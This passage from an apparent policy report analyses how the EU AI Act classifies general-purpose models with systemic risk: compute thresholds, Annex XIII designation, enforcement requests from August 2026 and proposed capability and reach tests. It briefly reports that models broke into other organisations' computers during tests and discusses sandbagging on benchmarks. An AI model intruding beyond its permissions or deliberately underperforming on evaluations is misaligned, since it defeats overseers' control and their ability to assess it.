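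The Act also covers customers who use a general tool for a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that starts using an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties. The original developer must then help by giving the employer information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

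Defenders of the list can also point to other protections. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including stricter ones for models with systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act covers the largest services. Because ChatGPT is now a designated search engine, the AI Office also supervises it under the AI Act, starting from the risk assessment that OpenAI must write under the Digital Services Act. This argument is much weaker for a small companion app with fifty thousand lonely users.

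Lawmakers can regulate a general system without relying on its intended purpose, as they did in the Digital Omnibus. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as any system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if its provider intended it for something else. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for chatbots that damage their users' mental health, but the Omnibus doesn't contain one.

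## How the European Union decides that a model carries systemic risk

Under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The test for systemic risk is spread over two definitions, two articles and an annex, which don't fit together perfectly.

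### The definition, element by element

The Act's narrower definition of systemic risk is in Article 3(65), on the European Commission's page of definitions. It has four elements, and a risk must meet all of them:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market, meaning the EU's internal market.
3. That impact comes either from the models' reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects can be actual or reasonably foreseeable, so nobody has to wait for the harm to happen.
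4. It can spread at scale across the value chain.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced GPAI models. The standard is relative, so it rises as the best models improve, without any amendment to the law. Programming skill that put a model among the best in 2024 may be ordinary today.

The word "specific" causes the most trouble. Hacker and colleagues work through three possible readings:

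- Only the most advanced models have this category of risk. Hardly anything would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest.
- The risk comes from capabilities that the most advanced models have, such as writing text, even if older models have them too. This would bring in large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

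They would prefer a more open test like the last one, but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk reflects current law. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, which both come in degrees, and the Commission's guidelines assume that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities.

If a new model makes a successful attack on a water network five times as likely as last year's models did, that risk is specific to its capabilities. If the new model and last year's models all reject qualified job applicants from one ethnic group equally often, that risk isn't specific to the new model's capabilities, however many applicants lose out. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Recital 110. In the copy of the Act hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the recital's examples of systemic risk include harmful bias and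 discrimination, as well as help with developing weapons, interference with critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves.

The market element is also odd because, read literally, it counts harm to people's health or rights only if that harm affects the market. If "market" just means commerce, a model that helped someone rig an election might not qualify unless it also hurt business. This narrow reading would fit the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading, in which law creates the market and fundamental rights are among its rules, so a serious violation of rights also affects the market. They admit that the wording doesn't settle which reading is right. The Digital Services Act has the same legal basis but no market condition, so lawmakers could apparently have left it out of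 the AI Act.

The value chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. A flaw that hundreds of products inherit fits the value-chain element well. Using a chatbot once to plan the release of a pathogen is a harder case, because the disease doesn't spread through products. The Commission still counts chemical and biological incidents as systemic risks, so it must read the element fairly loosely.

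The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. One patient's death from a misread scan presumably doesn't count as systemic risk, but such errors could if a new capability made them much more likely and they appeared in products across the EU.

The definition of a GPAI model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the systemic risk classification does not yet apply to them. Accidents during testing have shown that models can be dangerous before release too.

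### The capability route and the compute presumption

Under Article 51, a model can be classified as carrying systemic risk in two ways. The first is if it has high-impact capabilities, which must be evaluated with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do). The second is if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. These conditions come from the text on the Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026.

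Under the capability route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, this total includes pre-training (the long first phase in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text), fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model writes).

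Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters whose developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 10% below the threshold. If the developer then spends another 2 × 10^24 FLOP on synthetic data and fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

Under the recital, compute is only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. Lawmakers expected the Commission to adjust the threshold over time and to add benchmarks, and Article 51 requires it to do so by delegated act when necessary. As of 27 July 2026, the article still set the threshold at 10^25, a disputed figure, and named no benchmark.

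A fixed threshold also fits poorly with a definition based on comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission describes the threshold, in a question-and-answer page, as a way to single out those models. But as developers spend more on training, models well behind the best will also pass 10^25, and they will still be presumed to match the best until somebody shows otherwise.

A model below the threshold can also qualify if it performs as well as the most advanced models, and its provider then has the same duty to notify the Commission. The rules specify no benchmark or pass mark, so providers have to judge for themselves whether their model is that good, and they have an incentive to decide that it isn't.

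Article 51 reads as if high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as carrying systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that they are necessary but not sufficient, because a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might not present a risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65). In practice, the difference is probably about the burden of proof, which falls on the provider: a capable model is in the category unless its provider can show that it doesn't belong there.

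### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026.

The panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions of Article 51. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the alert must describe the facts and give reasons. An alert doesn't classify the model, but it lets the Commission use its investigative powers after informing the AI Board, where the member states sit.

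Annex XIII contains the criteria for designation. There are seven, which appear in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of the annex. The annex doesn't explain what each one is meant to show, but it is mostly easy to work out:

| Criterion | What it is evidence of | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The model's size, and so roughly how much it can learn | A small model with longer training can match a larger one |
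| Quality or size of the data set | How much there was to learn from | Quality is hard to measure |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | The total effort put into training; the substitutes help when the developer hasn't published the compute | Says little about how well the developer used it |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Which harms are possible, and which models are the right comparison | The state of the art differs for each type |
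| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Capability itself, and how much the model can do without a person | Results depend on the test and on the tools supplied |
| High impact on the internal market because of reach | How far a failure could spread through businesses | Registration doesn't show how much a business depends on the model |
| Number of registered end-users | How far a failure could spread among the public | No number marks the point where it becomes large |

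Most of these criteria concern what the model can do, and the last two concern how many people and firms it reaches. The types of input and output can matter a great deal for specialised work. For example, a model that designs proteins might lead its field with a small fraction of the compute of a large chatbot. The annex's only example of a special type of data is biological sequences. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for AI agents.

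Only the criterion on market impact has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption is weaker than the one for compute because it establishes only one of the seven criteria and doesn't classify the model by itself. The count is also only a rough measure of how much businesses depend on the model. A firm that registered once and no longer uses the model counts as much as a hospital group that uses it every day. If a software company builds the model into a product with a million customers, the model's provider may have only one registered business user. People who download a freely available model may not register at all.

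As in Article 7, the criteria have no weights or cut-off score. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so the Commission has considerable discretion.

It isn't clear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Suppose 200,000 European firms depend on a cheap, mediocre model. Article 51 refers to capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Recital 111 treats significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high capability. The Commission could designate the model on that basis. But under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model doesn't have, and its provider would argue this in court.

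### Notification, objections and reassessment

Article 52 requires the provider to act first. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will.

A company can know that a model will pass the threshold well before the model exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page explains that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. A company that reserves enough machines in January for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that will finish in June already knows that the model will pass the threshold, so it shouldn't wait until June to tell the Commission.

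The provider can object in the same notification. It has to show that, "exceptionally", the model doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, even though it meets the condition. A plausible example is a model that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a badly planned training run but performs no better than models trained with a tenth of the compute. An argument based on good safeguards would be less certain to succeed, because users may find ways around them.

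If the provider's arguments aren't sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and doesn't suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

If the provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, but only if it finds out about it. The AI Office has set up a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with providers, and another for companies that build products on GPAI models and want to complain about the developer.

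A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed, giving objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must consider the request but may decide not to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. By its wording, this procedure applies to models that the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria. Article 52 has no matching procedure for a model that entered the category through the compute threshold and has since fallen far behind the most advanced models.

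### Public security and national security

The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves the member states' powers in that area unchanged. The article also exempts AI systems that companies supply, or authorities use, exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

The Act's exclusion covers a targeting system made only for an army, but not a general-purpose model that a company sells to both a defence ministry and several thousand ordinary businesses, because the model's purpose isn't exclusively military. The exclusion also refers to AI systems and doesn't mention GPAI models, so the developer would most likely keep its duties for the model even if the ministry's own system were exempt.

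Yet "public security" is one of the interests in the definition of systemic risk. The Act doesn't define the term, but its definition of law enforcement includes protection against threats to public security, which suggests it means something close to police work. Public security and national security overlap heavily in the cases that matter most here. A government would call an attack on its power grid a threat to national security. Under the AI Act, the danger that a model could help the attacker is a foreseeable negative effect on public security, which the developer has to assess and reduce.

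The Commission can therefore regulate a company over a danger to the state, but only through the rules for products on the EU market. It has no say in how the state defends itself. If an intelligence service runs its own AI system for surveillance, the Act does not cover the risks this use poses to citizens, however many people they affect.

### The dispute over "most advanced"

Hacker and colleagues think the definition is conceptually wrong to tie systemic risk to the capabilities of individual frontier models. In finance, the concept concerns how the parts of a system interact, and even an unsophisticated bank can bring others down. Their own four criteria are scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity, none of which refers to how advanced a model is.

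They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

1. **A single model.** Many organisations depend on one model or platform, and its flaw appears everywhere at once.
2. **Several models.** Different models fail in similar or connected ways, for instance because their training data overlap. This level includes large numbers of AI agents that fail in parallel.
3. **A model in a platform.** A social network spreads what the model produces, or a recommendation algorithm creates a feedback loop with its users.
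4. **A model in an institution.** Police, courts or banks build a model into their decisions. A predictive policing system trained on biased records can send more officers to the same districts, which then produce more records.

The AI Act's test covers only the most capable models and assesses each one separately, so it misses the risk of several ordinary models failing together. The Act leaves platform-level problems partly to the Digital Services Act. Under Recital 118, when a model is built into a very large platform or search engine that already manages its risks under that law, regulators should presume that the corresponding AI Act duties are fulfilled, unless significant new systemic risks emerge. Annex III classifies some uses in policing and lending as high-risk, but that classification doesn't account for their combined effects across a country.

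Annex XIII measures size and reach, as the Basel method does in finance. It differs in having no criterion for whether customers could switch to another model on the day theirs fails.

Hacker and colleagues point out that less advanced technology has already caused harm. People have used image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of real women, and ageing AI in banks has caused recurring failures. They also describe a "moving target problem". When a better model appears, an older one may no longer count as one of the most advanced, although its risks and users have not changed. And if progress levels off, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced.

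The objection that the definition's standard shifts as better models are released is sound, but the procedure limits its practical effect. A model's training compute stays the same when a competitor releases a better model, so a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold remains above it unless the Commission raises the threshold. A designated model also keeps its designation until the Commission withdraws it.

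Regulators have a reasonable case for starting with the most advanced models, because new capabilities usually appear there first and nobody knows in advance exactly what they will be. Recital 111 notes that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only once it is on the market. With an older model, people have had time to see what goes wrong. Extra duties on the developer of a new model may also prevent a danger that doesn't exist yet, but they do little about one that a dozen existing models already create. Other scholars whom Hacker and colleagues cite compare the Act with financial regulation and describe the systemic-risk label as precaution under uncertainty more than a response to known threats to a system's stability. They mean this partly as a criticism, but precaution is a normal reason to regulate.

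The practical argument is that regulating interactions would take more information and staff. The Commission would need to know which firms depend on which models and how their failures are related, and even financial authorities, with decades of practice, are only beginning to collect such data about AI. Developers can simply report training compute. Shortly before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. A unit of that size can properly examine perhaps a dozen developers, but not every company with a widely used model.

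Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk broadly and state separately which models have duties under Article 55. They don't object to thresholds as such. Their proposal seems right, and defenders of the current approach would give up very little, because the same developers could have the same duties. The law would no longer imply that a model outside the category can't cause systemic harm. The change would not solve the problem of several models failing together, because each duty under Article 55 applies to one provider for its own model.

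### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes the extra duties for the most advanced models as a response to risks of large-scale harm, and mentions recent public concern about European cybersecurity and AI acting outside human control.

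The AI Office can demand documents and information, run its own evaluation of a model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A further regulation, which came into force on 10 August, sets rules for how providers must give access to a model for evaluation and how the Commission selects independent experts. It also covers the procedure before a fine, including a company's right to respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's page *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

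The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the same month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, so the later date may be when the news became public. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

The Commission sent companies two sets of questions. One covered safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and how developers monitor their models after release. The other, on compliance with copyright law, went to companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than thirty companies but wouldn't name them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série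 d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mondaq assigns all thirty-odd companies to the copyright set. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen puts the numbers at about ten companies for safety and about twenty for copyright, which fits the Commission's total better.

Virkkunen also confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Both American firms had admitted over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. With its safety questions, the Commission sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work because, Virkkunen said, the models have become so advanced that they are increasingly hard to assess. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she says that the risks are now mainly in cybersecurity, and that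 a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

A request for information comes before any formal investigation and doesn't imply that a company has broken the law. Ignoring one or giving a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. The questions continued into the autumn, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

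It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's August announcement on enforcement names no designated model, and a claim on the web that the Commission designated three in May 2026 is unconfirmed. A provider whose model passes the compute threshold has the duties of Article 55 even without a designation, unless the Commission accepts the provider's objections.

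## The dispute over the training-compute threshold

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Hardly anyone thinks compute measures danger well. The dispute is over whether regulators have a better measure and whether a threshold from 2023 still covers the right models.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can check it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study with the same title for the European Commission, add that compute costs money, so a threshold mostly affects companies with large budgets. (Heim is an author of both papers, so they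 aren't independent support.)

There is good but limited evidence that training compute predicts capability. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which models trained with more compute predict the next piece of text more accurately. Compute predicts average performance across many tasks less well, and performance on any single task poorly. This matters because a regulator may care about one particular task, such as breaking into computer networks.

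The best argument for a compute threshold is probably that compute can be calculated early. A regulator can't run a capability test until the model exists, and can't count users until people have started using it.

### One model, calculated two ways

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

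6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is almost four times the EU threshold but well below 10^26, the figure in South Korean and some US state rules. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed calculation that includes the extra work of relating tokens to each other in long texts. It comes to 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6% more.

The second method starts from the hardware:

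training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the developer gets in practice, typically 20% to 60% for language models. A hypothetical developer runs 16,000 chips for 70 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so the developer's estimate is also about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

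Having two methods helps with enforcement because the regulator can compare their estimates. The first method needs details of the model and its data, which developers like to keep secret. The second needs information that a cloud company renting out the chips would mostly have, although Erben and colleagues think it's unclear whether the AI Act lets the regulator demand it. The two estimates can differ by a factor of two when someone has to guess part of the information, so only a much larger gap would suggest false reporting.

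The formula can also place very large models below the EU threshold. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token, trained on as much text as Llama, comes to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the threshold, even though the model is more than twice Llama's size.

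### What the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They give these examples:

| Providers must count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
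| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Tests of the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can't access | Generating synthetic data that the public can access |
| The earlier training of any existing parameters that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a separate "parent" model that the new model learns from |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores the main model's answers |
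| | Research that helps only because the staff learn from it |

A developer also has to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10.

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run begins as development of the same model. A model that begins at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore pass the threshold a year later through further training. Providers can estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25.

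The guidelines also limit how a provider can object to the systemic-risk classification. It can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. But the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the category. In its view, a capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties. Hacker and colleagues argue that near-perfect safeguards might take a model outside the definition, but a provider would have to persuade a court of this.

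### The one-third rule

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model carries systemic risk, a company that exceeds that threshold also takes on the duties for systemic risk.

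The Commission chose a relative limit because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same amount of new data. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 10^25 FLOP, the systemic-risk threshold itself, to modify the model without reaching that limit.

If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For a company modifying a model as large as Llama, the limit would be about a quarter as high if the original developer kept its compute secret.

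The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use this much compute. The law firm DLA Piper objects that fine-tuning can substantially change a model's capabilities with far less compute and small data sets. The general test of significant change could still cover such fine-tuning, but a company that relies on the numerical test will usually conclude that it has no duties as a provider.

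### The case against compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as recent examples. A threshold based on the compute used to train the best models of 2023 will therefore, over time, miss equally capable models.

Reinforcement learning causes a related problem. In this training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. It usually follows pre-training and can greatly improve specific skills with modest compute. DeepSeek reportedly used about 20% of R1's compute on it. This compute counts towards the total, but two models with the same total can now differ considerably in capability. If developers kept reusing old base models and improving them this way with little compute, regulators could no longer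 rely on compute for early warning. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, but they also say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, which is a reason to doubt forecasts in this area.

The AI Act counts only compute that developers use to enhance a model before deployment, so compute that the model uses after release doesn't count. Models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better with more computing time. A customer who pays for more of that time can get better results without changing the model's training total.

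Then there is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses it to teach a small model whose own training takes 4 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, the developer has to count the cost of generating private training data with the parent, but not the cost of training the parent. The small model may well stay below the threshold even though it has inherited much of what the larger one can do. (DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring companies to count the original model's compute, but the Commission's annex expressly lists it among the things they can leave out.)

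Rules about what counts toward the threshold may also influence how companies design their training. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition gives developers a reason to choose methods that comply technically but avoid its purpose. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticizes thresholds based on a single quantity as a significant departure from the AI Act's original approach, which focused on the context in which people use a system, whatever the technology.

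These objections are serious if the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models. They matter less if the regulator only uses it to decide which models to examine first, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and can hear objections about one above it. Erben and colleagues defend the second use. They would set the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability.

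The choice between these aims also determines which way the threshold should move. The Commission would have to lower it as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to keep covering models as capable as the best of 2023. Continuing to cover only the most advanced models would instead mean raising it as developers spend more. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for adjustments to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities compares models with the most advanced ones, which favours raising the threshold.

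### How many models pass, and whether to raise the line

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so any count of models above 10^25 FLOP depends partly on estimates. Erben and colleagues used data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, to forecast the number on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their forecasts range from 25 to 2,007 models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Even the low forecasts suggest more models than a unit of 36 people can examine thoroughly.

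Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 because the present one covers older models that probably don't pose systemic risks. The higher threshold would exclude Llama 3.1 405B. However, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the same problem would return about a year and a half after a tenfold increase in the threshold.

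According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but by April it hadn't committed to doing so. No delegated act had changed the threshold by late July 2026, days before enforcement began. Frequent changes would make it harder for companies to plan, since training a large model takes months. But the number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing, and the regulator must either give each one attention or leave its duties without proper checks. Raising the threshold seems reasonable, provided the Commission is willing to designate the efficient or distilled models that would then fall below it.

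### A threshold that moves

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six studies on general-purpose models in October 2025, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Outside experts wrote the studies, which don't represent the Commission's position.

Erben and colleagues describe a dynamic threshold set at, for example, a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It would rise as training runs grew, without anyone having to amend the rule.

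With a moving threshold, a company planning a model couldn't be sure which rules would apply by the time it finished. Leading developers could also influence the threshold through what they disclose. A company that announced a very large training run would raise the threshold and might exempt its own smaller models. Because the threshold would still depend only on compute, it would miss efficient models, as a fixed one does.

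For these reasons, Erben and colleagues prefer a permanent expert body that would watch the trend and hold reviews twice a year. This would take more staff, but the experts could consider efficiency and evidence of actual risk along with the size of training runs.

### Testing capabilities directly

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests testing models on a set of existing benchmarks and combining the results into one score. The regulator would choose a reference model that only just qualifies as having high-impact capabilities, and any model that scored at least as high would qualify too.

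To set the weights, they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this combination works as a rough measure of general ability. With more than 30 models and four benchmarks, they get the weights in this table, which also applies them to an invented model:

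| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Invented model's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 | 70% | 1.82 |
| GPQA-diamond | Very hard expert questions | 3.27 | 50% | 1.64 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 | 60% | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 | 90% | 1.78 |

The last column adds up to 6.62, and subtracting a constant of 5.25 gives the invented model a score of 1.37. This is higher than the 0.99 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the example reference model, so the invented model would have high-impact capabilities.

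To save money, a weak model could stop early. In their illustration, one that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests.

This method would catch an efficient or distilled model that a compute threshold misses. But benchmarks quickly become saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top three models score within one percentage point of its ceiling, and they thought HumanEval might already have reached that point by May 2025. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so the regulator would also need a new reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months.

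Companies could also deliberately make a model score badly, which is known as sandbagging. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because developers advertise their benchmark results. They also propose that the regulator's own result take precedence if it is substantially higher. A harder problem is that general ability isn't the same as danger. A model could pass the threshold because it is good at mathematics and still be of little use for attacking a power grid. The score fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities well, but that definition may not identify the right risks.

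### Counting users

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, look at harm that depends on how many people use a model. Their main concern is bias. If a chatbot leans slightly towards one side of a political question, the effect on one user may be trivial, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. A model doesn't have to be advanced to do this. They consider these risks less severe than those from frontier capabilities and think reach alone couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think the harm is almost certainly happening already.

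They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, such as by typing a question into a chatbot. People who only read an article that the chatbot wrote don't count, because otherwise nearly everyone on the internet would be within reach of every major model.

Each month, companies that offer access to a model would report three figures for it:

1. registered users who sent more than a set number of requests through an app or website
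2. internet addresses that did the same without registering
3. customers who made more than a set number of requests from their own software

The regulator would add up the figures from all companies that offer the same model. A single customer in the third group might run an app with two million users, so that customer would also have to report how many users it has. The total would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to make little difference.

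They reject easier methods such as download figures and online mentions, which show that a model is popular but not how many people in the EU used it last month. They also reject surveys, because the Act classifies models, and most people know they use ChatGPT but not which version of which model answers them.

The regulator would need to set two thresholds, one to determine which companies must report and another to determine when reach becomes a factor in a model's systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues suggest thousands of users for the first and millions for the second. Nobody has the data to set them precisely, so they would have companies start reporting several months before the thresholds are set. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

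Using reach as a criterion would also bring in more companies and draw the regulator into disputes about what counts as political bias. It still wouldn't cover a model with few users in a critical place, such as a hospital or a power network, and Röttger and colleagues leave such models out of their definition. But it would address harms that compute thresholds and capability tests largely miss.

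### ESM3, a model that doesn't use language

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use ESM3 to design medicines and vaccines. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 could also help someone develop a biological weapon, and that EU law barely regulates the model.

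The family has versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the company offers the larger ones only through its own service, with safety filters. Unless the company trained on the same data many times, the smallest version falls below both the 10^23 FLOP threshold for a general-purpose model and the higher threshold for systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put it between the two thresholds, but that figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, the usual approximation gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

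Even the largest version of ESM3 doesn't meet the other part of the test in the European Commission's guidelines, which requires a model to be able to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 produces amino-acid sequences and protein structures. The Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and so handle a wider range of tasks than any other type of output. The guidelines' examples of models outside the category include one that plays chess and one that models weather or physical systems, even when trained with 10^24 FLOP.

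The Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose, and the guidelines' language test excludes models that specialise in biology. This is odd because the lawmakers apparently had biological dangers in mind. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of data to consider when designating a model, and Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk.

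Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 is general within its field, since it can predict structures, infer functions and design new proteins without separate training for each task. Recital 98 partly supports them, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as significantly general. The guidelines also allow an exception for a model that fails the numerical and language test but performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't settle whether several tasks in one science count as "a wide range".

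They propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly, accept ESM3 as a general-purpose model and designate it under Annex XIII.
- It could revise its guidelines by dropping the language requirement or adding a test for generality within one field.
- Lawmakers could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
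- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

They consider the first option the easiest in the short term and would combine it with the second. The Commission can do both by itself. An amendment would solve the problem more reliably but take much longer. Export controls wouldn't stop someone already inside the EU.

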